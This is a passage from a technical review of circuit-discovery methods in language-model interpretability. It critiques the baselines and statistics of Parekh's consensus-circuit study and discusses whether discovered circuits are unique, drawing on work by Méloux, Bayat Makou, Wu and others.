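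Requiring a connected circuit can also change the gap between two rankings. Elimadi compared integrated gradients with EAP-GP, a newer method that averages gradients along a different path. Switching from the plain top *k* to a greedy connected selection raised the area under the name-completion curve by 0.81 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for EAP-GP, widening the lead that integrated gradients already had. The gap barely changed on the later-year task.

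The check covered one small model, and Elimadi warns that the EAP-GP code, written without a public reference version, may contain an error. The result is still a reason to use the same selection rule for a circuit and its ranked baseline. If the circuit is connected and the baseline is a plain top *k*, part of the circuit's advantage may come from the connections.

### Choosing a baseline

| Question | Comparison |
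|---|---|
| Did the search do better than chance? | Random sets of the same size |
| Does the circuit improve on sorting parts by score? | The same number of top-ranked parts, using the best available ranking |
| Do these particular parts matter, beyond their influence? | Sets matched for size, influence, layer and connections |
| Is one ranking better than another? | Faithfulness curves with the same prompts and selection rule |
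| Does the model need the circuit for this task in particular? | Damage to this task and to others when the circuit is removed |

For a hand-picked part of an attribution graph, the most informative baseline is usually a matched one, made up of other nodes with the same influence, layers and connections. Researchers who label 20 nodes as the steps of a calculation don't claim that these are the 20 most influential, and they may have left out more influential ones on purpose, so doing worse than the top 20 would not refute their explanation. But if the matched nodes worked equally well, the ablation would not support the particular steps they describe.

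## A worked case: consensus circuits against ranked and random edges

*CIRCUS*, a study by Parekh that first appeared in March 2026, addresses the problem that pruning one attribution graph at different thresholds gives different circuits. It prunes the graph several times and keeps only the edges that survive every time. It then compares the resulting circuits with random, ranked and matched baselines. The main experiments used 50 prompts on Gemma 2 2B and 20 on Llama 3.2 1B.

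Parekh concludes that these "consensus circuits" outperform both influence-ranked and random edges, and that activation patching confirms their causal relevance. The patching experiments give some support to the causal claim, but the advantage over ranked and random edges depends mostly on how the study defined its scores and baselines.

### Building the consensus circuit

The method starts from a single full attribution graph. It prunes this graph $B$ times, each time with a different pair of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. If $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that remain under setting $b$, the stability of an edge $e$ is

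$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right],$$

which is the share of settings that keep it. The consensus circuit contains the edges with a stability of 1. Computing the graph is the expensive step, so the repeated pruning adds little cost.

A lower stability cutoff gives a larger circuit. Across 25 settings on one prompt, 180 edges had a stability of 1, while 1,588 had at least 0.5 and 8,178 had at least 0.2.

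High stability means only that an edge does not depend on the exact thresholds. *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh's blog post about the study, describes a broader procedure that also varies the attribution method and the examples, and keeps an edge if it appears in more than half of the runs. The experiments varied only the thresholds and required an edge to appear in every run. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated their edge scores on resampled prompts, which can reveal errors that changing the thresholds cannot.

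The circuit also depends on the transcoder, since a different one would supply different nodes. Parekh leaves testing this for future work. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the download page for a version of the circuit-tracer library, lists two cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, one with 426,000 features and one with 2.5 million. Researchers could therefore compare circuits from the two without training anything, but they would first have to work out which features correspond.

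### What happens when the settings are nested

Suppose a graph has six edges and three settings keep the following:

| Setting | Edges kept | 
|---|---|
| Strict | a, b |
| Medium | a, b, c, d |
| Loose | a, b, c, d, e, f |

The consensus is {a, b}, the same as the strict graph, and the medium and loose settings have no effect on it. The stability scores are 1 for a and b, 2/3 for c and d, and 1/3 for e and f, so they sort the edges into three groups. The score used for pruning already ranks the edges in more detail.

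The consensus is more interesting when the settings are strict in different ways. One setting might keep few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while another keeps many nodes but only their strongest edges. If three such settings keep {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, the consensus is {a}, which no single setting produces.

Parekh's follow-up analyses used three settings, which appear to have been nested. On one prompt, the consensus had 625 edges and the union of the three graphs had 25,478. Leaving out the setting with thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges increased the consensus to 6,917 edges, while leaving out either of the other settings did not change it.

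The overlaps between the graphs fit the same pattern. Parekh measured them with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two graphs share by the number in either. The three values ranged from 0.025 to 0.27, with a mean of 0.13. If the graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, each contained in the next, the values would be

$$\frac{625}{25{,}478} \approx 0.025, \qquad \frac{625}{6{,}917} \approx 0.09, \qquad \frac{6{,}917}{25{,}478} \approx 0.27,$$

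and their mean would be 0.13. The consensus on this prompt is therefore almost certainly the graph from the 0.6 and 0.95 setting. The study calls that setting the "loosest", but it keeps the fewest edges. The headline result that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union then just compares the smallest graph with the largest.

Nested graphs of very different sizes always have a low overlap, even though the larger graph contains every edge of the smaller one. The low overlap is therefore not enough to show that the settings disagree, as Parekh interprets it. If they did disagree, their consensus would be more informative.

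The study also labels 6,214 edges "contingent", meaning that they had a lot of influence but only one or two settings kept them. It suggests that they are alternative pathways to the same answer. But when the settings are nested, a contingent edge is just one that ranked too low for the strictest setting, so it could belong to the same pathway as the consensus edges.

Researchers using this method also still have to choose which threshold settings to include. On the same prompt, a different set of three settings gave a consensus of 887 edges, and a grid of five node thresholds and five edge thresholds gave 180. Adding a setting can only shrink the consensus or leave it unchanged. The grid includes settings that are strict in different ways, so its consensus need not match any single graph, but it can't be larger than the smallest graph in the grid.

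### Influence retained

The study's main score is influence retained. If $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$ and $E$ is the set of all edges in the full graph, a circuit $C$ has

$$\text{influence retained}(C) = \frac{\sum_{e \in C} |w_e|}{\sum_{e \in E} |w_e|}.$$

If the absolute edge weights add up to 200 in the graph and 162 in the circuit, influence retained is 162/200 = 0.81. This score counts every edge by its own weight, even if almost nothing from that edge reaches the output. The name is confusing because researchers use a different, path-based influence for pruning. Adding an edge can never lower the score, so two circuits can be compared fairly only if they have the same number of edges.

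The main comparison used nine settings:

| Result | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence retained by the consensus | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consensus beat influence-ranked edges | 47 of 50 prompts | 19 of 20 prompts |
| Consensus beat random edges | 37 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| Best single setting beat the consensus | 44 of 50 | 14 of 20 |

The Gemma results are surprising because the consensus beat the ranked edges more often than it beat the random edges, even though a ranked baseline should be harder to beat.

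### Why the ranked edges lost

Because influence retained is a sum of absolute edge weights, no consensus circuit can retain more influence than the same number of edges with the largest absolute weights. The consensus circuit retained more than the ranked baseline on 47 of 50 prompts, so the study must have ranked the baseline edges by something other than absolute weight.

The likely candidate is the score that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning edges, or something close to it. That score is the edge's share of its target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and it can rank edges very differently from their weights. Suppose a graph contains only these two edges, each of which is the only input to its target:

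| Edge | Weight | Influence of its target | Pruning score | Influence retained if kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

A one-edge ranked baseline would keep edge B, which leads to a node that matters for the output. A circuit containing only edge A would score 0.91 against the baseline's 0.09, although edge A leads to a node with almost no influence on the output.

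Other figures in the study confirm that it uses two different measures. On the prompt with 625 consensus edges, those edges have an influence retained of 0.78 relative to the full graph, but they account for only 47.2% of the influence of all the edges that at least one setting kept. If both figures used the same measure, the second would be at least as high as the first, because it divides the influence of the same edges by a smaller total.

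The wins over ranked edges therefore show that ranking edges by influence does not maximize their absolute weight, but they are not evidence that the consensus contains more important edges. If Parekh had ranked the baseline by absolute weight, the consensus could not have won, and the useful result would have been how close it came. A more informative test would keep the influence ranking and compare the two sets by intervening on their edges in the model.

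Stability made little difference to the ranking's score, even on the study's own measure. At 625 edges on the same prompt, the top edges scored 0.73 whether ranked by influence alone or by influence multiplied by stability. Including stability raised the score at 400 edges (from 0.67 to 0.71) and slightly lowered it at 2,500 (from 0.86 to 0.84).

### The best single setting

The best single setting usually beat the consensus, but Parekh identified that setting only after seeing the results. A researcher with a new prompt would have to choose a setting in advance, so this comparison is a hard test of the consensus.

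Some of the best single setting's advantage over the consensus comes from being picked from nine. If the consensus were no better or worse than an ordinary single setting, each of the ten candidates would be equally likely to score highest, and the best of the nine single settings would beat the consensus 90% of the time. On Gemma it did so on 88% of the prompts, close to the expected rate. On Llama it did so on 70%, and a result that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The consensus may therefore be better than a typical single setting on Llama, but there is no sign of this on Gemma.

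This calculation assumes that the best setting was chosen separately for each prompt and that the comparison adjusted for size in some way. Without an adjustment, a single setting's graph could never retain less influence than the consensus, because it contains the whole consensus.

### Why random edges sometimes did as well

On Gemma, the consensus failed to beat random edges on 13 of the 50 prompts with nine settings and on 30 with five. Yet stable edges have far more influence than unstable ones. In one test, when Parekh deleted single edges from the graph and recalculated its total influence, the total fell about 18 times as much for edges that all three settings had kept as for edges that only two had kept. The direction of this result was predictable, because pruning keeps the edges with the most influence, but the result makes the success of random edges harder to understand.

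It is also hard to explain by luck. A random set with a share $q$ of the edges in a pool contains, on average, the same share of the pool's total weight. It can therefore hold at least 81% of the weight in at most $q/0.81$ of the draws, since otherwise its average would be higher than $q$. In the example with 625 edges, the consensus had 2.5% of the edges in the union. Random sets of this size could match a score of 0.81 in at most 3% of draws, which is one or two prompts out of 50. To match it on 13 of the 50 prompts, they would need to contain at least 21% of the pool.

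The random baseline is therefore probably not an equal number of edges drawn from the whole union and scored in the same way. The edges may have come from a much smaller pool, such as a single pruned graph. That would be a strict test, and failing it on 13 prompts would count less against the consensus circuits. But if the random sets were larger than the consensus or were scored with a different formula, we could learn very little from the number of wins.

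The consensus beat random edges on 20 prompts with five settings and on 37 with nine, so its apparent advantage depends heavily on the researcher's arbitrary choice of how many settings to use. This is a problem because the method was meant to reduce that kind of dependence.

### What the patching tested

The patching experiments are the study's best evidence because they change the model itself. They treat the residual stream as a grid of slots, one for each combination of layer and token position. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh damaged the model's computation by setting randomly chosen slots to zero. The original values then went back into the slots where a circuit has nodes. The recovery is the resulting increase in the logit of the original answer:

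| Slots restored | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Random nodes | 6.8 |
| Influence-matched nodes | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes beat the random nodes on 18 of the 20 prompts and the matched nodes on 17. If they had an even chance of winning each comparison, results this lopsided would be very unlikely (p = 0.0004 and p = 0.0026). The consensus nodes' recovery was 57% of the full union's.

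This supports the claim that the consensus nodes are where the model holds information it needs for the answer. It does not test the features there, because restoring a slot restores everything in the residual stream at that point, including features outside the circuit and anything the transcoder missed. It does not test the edges either, because another circuit with nodes in the same slots would get the same score even if all its edges were wrong. This matters because the method selects edges, and the nodes are only a by-product.

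Some slots also have a built-in advantage in this test. The logits depend only on the slot at the last token after the last layer, so restoring that slot brings back the original output exactly, regardless of damage elsewhere. If that slot is damaged, restoring other slots alone can't help. Attribution graphs trace influence backwards from the output, so their most influential nodes may often be in late layers at the last token. A circuit could do well for that reason alone. A baseline matched for layer and token position would show how much of the consensus circuit's lead remains.

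### Why the matched nodes did worse than random ones

Nodes with about as much influence as the consensus nodes recovered less than a quarter as much as random nodes did. If influence predicted recovery, they should have recovered about as much as the consensus nodes, or at least more than random nodes.

The most plausible explanation is that the matched sets had to exclude the consensus nodes. If the consensus includes the crucial late slots, a matched set can't restore them, while a random set that may overlap with the consensus will sometimes include them. The matching may also have been poor, because the consensus contains many of the graph's most influential nodes, which are hard to match.

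Both explanations make the consensus's lead over the matched nodes less impressive than it looks. The comparison may reflect which slots were still available rather than whether stability adds anything beyond influence. If the matching was good, influence would be a poor guide to what matters in the model, which would be a problem for the study's other comparisons because they are based on influence.

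### Weaker results from the other interventions

Removing the nodes separated the groups much less than restoring them did. The logit of the original answer fell by 22.2 when Parekh ablated the consensus nodes, by 20.1 for random nodes and by 16.1 for matched nodes. It fell further for the consensus nodes than for the matched nodes on 16 of the 20 prompts, but the average drop was only about 10% larger than for random nodes. An ablation this drastic barely distinguishes important nodes from unimportant ones, because removing either kind does so much harm.

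Parekh also repeated the patching experiment, replacing half of the slots with values from another prompt instead of zeros. This is closer to ordinary activation patching and less likely to put the model into an unnatural state.

| Measure | Damage with zeros | Damage with values from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from consensus nodes | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| Recovery from random nodes | 6.8 | 3.5 |
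| Recovery from matched nodes | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Consensus beat random | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Consensus beat matched | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The consensus nodes still recovered the most on average, and the 95% confidence interval for their lead over random nodes, 1.3 to 7.1, excludes zero. But winning on 12 or 13 of 20 prompts could easily happen by chance, so the average lead must come mainly from large wins on some prompts. The more realistic test therefore suggests that the consensus nodes are in useful places for some prompts, but not that they reliably beat random ones.

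The study also compares "faithfulness" values of 0.0010 and 0.40. Despite the name, this metric measures how much distributions of influence differ within the graph, not how much of the model's behavior the circuit preserves. Parekh acknowledges that the study did not test circuits by removing all other edges from the replacement model.

### The conference version

Parekh presented a later version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. According to its abstract, the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union and retains 86% of the full graph's "causal influence", and its advantage holds on 94% of the Gemma prompts and 95% of the Llama prompts. These percentages equal 47 of 50 and 19 of 20, so the claim probably comes from the earlier comparison with ranked edges and has the same weakness. In the abstract, Parekh also reports the advantage on 50 reasoning tasks covering arithmetic,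 common sense and science.

The abstract says that activation patching validated the 86% figure. In the March experiments, however, patching measured how much the logit recovered after Parekh restored certain slots. Logit recovery is a different quantity from the share of edge weight in the circuit, so a good result on one does not confirm the other.

A circuit that retains less influence isn't always less faithful, if faithfulness means preserving the model's output. This contradicts a new claim that influence retained works as a certificate, with a smaller value "provably" meaning a less faithful circuit. Suppose a logit is the sum of three incoming edges with weights of 5, −5 and 1, so its value is 1.

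| Edges kept | Influence retained | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 1 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 | 6 |
| 1 only | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 1 |

The circuit that retains the least influence reproduces the logit exactly, because the two edges it leaves out cancel, while the circuit that retains six times as much influence gets the logit badly wrong. A proof of the claim would have to rule out such cancellation or define faithfulness differently. For example, if faithfulness meant how much of the graph's total edge weight the circuit preserves, the claim would be true by definition.

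The conference version also proposes using the method to flag a model's low-confidence outputs for a person to review. The abstract reports a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.90, so 78% of the flagged outputs needed review, and the method caught 90% of all the outputs that did. Whether these figures are good depends on how many outputs needed review. If 70% did, flagging every output would give a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.

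The obvious baseline for this task is the probability the model gives its answer. In the March study, influence retained and this probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 over 20 prompts, with a wide confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.89. Influence retained may therefore largely repeat information that the model's output already provides. According to the abstract, the method adds only 16% more compute, but this presumably comes on top of building an attribution graph, which takes far more computation than answering the prompt. To justify that computation, the method would need to catch mistakes that the model's probabilities miss.

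## Uniqueness: whether a circuit that passes is the mechanism

A circuit that beats every random set it is compared with may still be one of a huge number that would do so. A graph with 32,000 edges contains about $10^{1335}$ sets of 625 edges. If only one set in a trillion passed a faithfulness test, a passing circuit would beat 100 random sets almost every time, yet about $10^{1323}$ sets would pass. Many of these would differ only by a few useless edges, which hardly matters, but some might describe different ways of reaching the answer.

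Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine a unique value for it. A faithfulness test identifies a mechanism only if exactly one circuit passes it.

### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating a node sets it to 0.

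| Kept in the circuit | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the model's normal output, so faithfulness doesn't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. More data wouldn't help, because the circuits give the same output on every input. The last two columns distinguish them, because only the circuit with both nodes responds to every intervention as the model does.

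In a large model, researchers usually don't know which intervention would distinguish the candidate circuits. In that case, the paper recommends reporting the whole class of circuits that pass.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a related result for transformers, under simplifying assumptions that include a linear approximation. Suppose two sets of edges have little overlap, but their contributions to each logit differ by at most $\delta$. Swapping one set for the other changes the gap between two logits by at most $2\delta$. If the correct answer leads by more than $2\delta$, both circuits predict it. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so it doesn't show that language models contain them.

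### Counting every explanation of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. 85 of its subnetworks computed the function perfectly when run by themselves.

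They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

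The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

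These results prove that the usual tests do not guarantee a single explanation. The counts probably don't carry over to language models, because "exclusive or" has only four input combinations, so a wrong subnetwork has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, though some researchers would consider them the same mechanism.

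### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a word-copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The experiment had five conditions, which differed only in the words used. In four of them, all the words came from a single band, based on how often they appear in Pythia's training data. The fifth, a control, sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

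The researchers ran the ACDC algorithm on three separate sets of prompts for each model and condition. The 75 resulting circuits did well on the usual tests. Each beat 100 random edge sets, although those edges came from the whole graph and didn't have to form connected paths. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six.

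The circuits nevertheless contained different edges, as the Jaccard index shows:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.39 share about 56% of their edges. The frequency band had a small but statistically clear effect on which edges ACDC selected, but the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", because the differences in edges could be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

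The averages hide one large exception in the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the two rarer ones, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on the more common ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

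Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in models with more than 70M parameters. The smaller set of edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14% in the 1.4B model.

The study also reports that "band-specific" edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test appears to have added every edge outside the all-five core, including many that several bands share. The paper defines band-specific edges as ones found in a single condition, but in every model the reported benefit equals the entire gap between that core and the full circuit.

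Circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. It was statistically significant when the researchers replaced ablated values with values from other prompts, but not when they replaced them with averages. However, the estimated advantage with averages was larger in the three biggest models, at about 5 to 7 points, so modest specialization remains possible.

In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on one band into a run on another. In models with more than 70M parameters, the output followed the copied value at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. This worked best in later layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result is good evidence that the model represents the answer the same way across bands, but not that it computes the answer the same way.

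### A case with two real mechanisms

To test whether the procedure could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. These six models therefore used different parts for the two rules.

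ACDC and the transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 58% accurate on the other. This was an easy case because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLPs, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would find two similar mechanisms in a large pretrained model.

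### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

Whether a circuit appears complete also depends on which edges the test keeps. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the circuit's own edges, while source-level evaluation is looser and keeps every edge leaving any component where a circuit edge starts.

Suppose component $A$ reads the prompt and writes to $C$, $D$ and the output $Y$, and $C$ and $D$ also write to $Y$. The logit difference is the sum of the three contributions to $Y$, and ablating the edge that carries a contribution reduces that contribution to zero. A proposed circuit contains only $A \to C$ and $C \to Y$.

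| Edge | Contribution to Y | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | none directly | kept | kept |
| A → D | none directly | ablated | kept |
| A → Y | 3 | ablated | kept |
| C → Y | 1 | kept | kept |
| D → Y | 2 | ablated | ablated |
| Total | 6 in the full model | 1 | 4 |

The circuit preserves 17% of the logit difference in the first test and 67% in the second. The increase comes entirely from $A \to Y$, an edge that is not in the circuit.

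Bayat Makou and colleagues found the rise of up to 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model, where the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. The full circuits could not have gained this much, because they already scored 88% at edge level. In the 70M model the gain was 22 points. The gain was probably smaller there partly because a component has about 24 outgoing edges on average in the smallest model and about 197 in the largest, so keeping all of them restores much more of the network in the largest model.

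Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look like the whole mechanism. It also gives identical scores to two circuits that have different edges but the same starting components.

### Why discovered circuits vary

Two studies examined this variation, mainly for attribution patching with integrated gradients. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With basic attribution patching, it often exceeded the average effect, so the approximation added noise.

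This alone need not make a circuit unstable. If an edge's effect varies by half its average from prompt to prompt, the average over 100 prompts will vary by only about 5%. But the search has to keep or drop each edge, so even a small change can determine whether it keeps an edge near the cutoff.

Across three tasks and three models, circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling caused the most variation, which is odd because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size or in some other way.

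The search settings mattered even more. In one comparison on the later-year task, two versions of the method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On name completion, every circuit in the same comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits fail the test of matching the model, the differences between them give little evidence about how many different circuits can pass it.

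Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from limited data or approximation error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. None of the five Pythia models reached that threshold even within one band, although their circuits were largely interchangeable. The guideline is useful for claims about particular edges, but a circuit can fail it and still perform reliably.

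Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the scoring formula. If integrated gradients take $K$ steps from a contrasting prompt to the original, and $g_k$ and $a_k$ are the gradient of the output measure and the activation at step $k$, the usual score and their replacement, called conductance, are

$$\text{IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

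The usual score treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Suppose the activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 4. The output changes by 4, which is also the conductance. The usual score is 20, because it multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 2.

Across four models and three tasks, the circuits that conductance found on resampled datasets had similar or higher overlap than those found with integrated gradients, and were about equally faithful. Some of the instability under integrated gradients therefore came from the method itself.

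Wu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about rephrased prompts. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb agreement circuits formed two groups based on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Noise in the method would have made circuits within a group differ too, so this split is better evidence of different mechanisms than the small differences between word-frequency bands.

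As the copying study shows, low overlap still isn't proof. Testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would be stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues do describe one case where patching a circuit found on another prompt, to encourage plural verbs, made the model favor singular ones. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

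They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on a single prompt if the full model's effect there is close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit is off by 20 times the model's effect, but the difference is only 0.2.

### An unstable method or a redundant model

There are two main ways to read these results. Either the search is unreliable and keeps missing the one real circuit, or the model contains several routes to the answer and the search finds different ones. They make different predictions:

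| Test | If the search is unreliable | If the model has separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| Use exact scores and more prompts | Circuits become more alike | Different circuits continue to pass |
| Keep only edges found in most runs | The result works well | The result may contain only pieces of each route |
| Remove one complete circuit | The behavior disappears | Another route can preserve it |
| Remove several circuits, separately and together | Each removal does about as much damage as removing them all | Removing them together does much more damage |

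The copying results mostly fit the first reading. The edges common to most conditions were enough for nearly full performance, and removing one circuit almost always eliminated the behavior. On a separate importance ranking, most band-specific edges ranked too low for a circuit of that size, while edges in the all-five core ranked well above the cutoff.

An unreliable search can't fully explain why different circuits pass. If only one set of edges could do the task, errors in the search would produce circuits that fail. Most likely, the models have a common core with many small detours around it, and the search selects among the detours somewhat arbitrarily. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise find direct support for unstable extraction and for several valid subgraphs, but not for fully independent routes. They say that settling whether such routes exist would require removing several circuits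 in a targeted way.

Punzo and colleagues came close to such a test with their circuits for animacy. They removed the original circuit and ran the search again on the remaining edges. In all four models, the best new circuits recovered almost none of the behavior. This is evidence against a compact backup that uses entirely different edges, but not against alternatives that share edges with the original, since removing an essential shared edge would break those too.

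Redundancy may also vary between prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Because every subset was tested, these alternatives were not search errors. They may not be backup mechanisms, though, because a small change can alter an uncertain answer. Zero ablation and replacement with values from other prompts also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of alternatives depends on the type of ablation.

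### Consequences for attribution graphs

An attribution graph's edge weights are exact for a given prompt and transcoder, which avoids one source of variation. The choice of transcoder and the pruning thresholds can still change the circuit a researcher reports. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whole heads and MLPs, and leave open whether circuits made of features have the same problem.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that using smaller units doesn't remove this problem. Circuits made of whole components were similar across inputs for the same task, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as their own. Neuron circuits mainly affected their own task, but shared few neurons across inputs. Sparse feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like the neuron circuits. Both the component and neuron circuits had passed necessity tests.

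Uniqueness isn't always necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Any circuit that reliably predicts a model's behavior may be good enough for a practical purpose. But reliable prediction is not enough to show that a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of "Texas". Testing that claim requires intervening on the "Texas" step in the original model.

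## Explaining outputs: what the graphs add to simpler methods

An attribution graph needs a trained transcoder, a backward pass for almost every active feature, and a person to read it. Often people only want to know which words of the prompt led to an answer, or whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Simpler methods exist for both questions, so the graphs are worth the extra work only if they explain or predict something that those methods miss.

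### Flow between tokens

The simplest graphs of a transformer have one node for each token after each layer, with edges based on attention. Abnar and Zuidema introduced two ways to read such a graph in 2020. Both average the attention patterns of a layer's heads and give half the weight to the residual stream. The edge into token $i$ from token $j$ in layer $\ell$ has the weight

$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^\ell_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\right),$$

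where $\bar{A}^\ell$ is the average attention pattern and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path from a prompt token to the final position, then adds up all the paths. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the token to the final position. Both need only one forward pass, but they ignore what information the heads move between positions and what the MLPs do.

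Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, took the vectors themselves into account. Each node in their graph is a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \cdots + z_m$, and the importance of an edge is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right).$$

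Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the incoming vectors were the numbers 4 and −1, their total would be 3, and the 4 would have a proximity of 2 and the −1 a proximity of 0. The method therefore drops contributions that oppose the total, whereas the influence score counts them by size.

The search starts at the final position, keeps every incoming edge above a threshold, and repeats this at each node it reaches. On 50 name-completion prompts, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes, and it found largely the same heads as Wang and colleagues. It also found heads that were active on almost every prompt. These disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names.

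In the later-year task, the choice of contrasting prompt affects which heads appear important. Changing the starting year to one ending in 01 left the important heads almost unchanged, because the model still has to avoid 00. With a year ending in 00, the heads that handle the comparison became less important. Information flow routes use only one prompt, so they don't require choosing a contrasting one.

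### Passing influence through generated text

A model's final answer may depend mostly on text it has just written. Many methods explain an answer by scoring the direct effect of each prompt token on each answer token and adding up the scores. If the model first works out that a train arrives at 5 pm and then uses that time in its answer, the direct scores can miss the departure time in the prompt.

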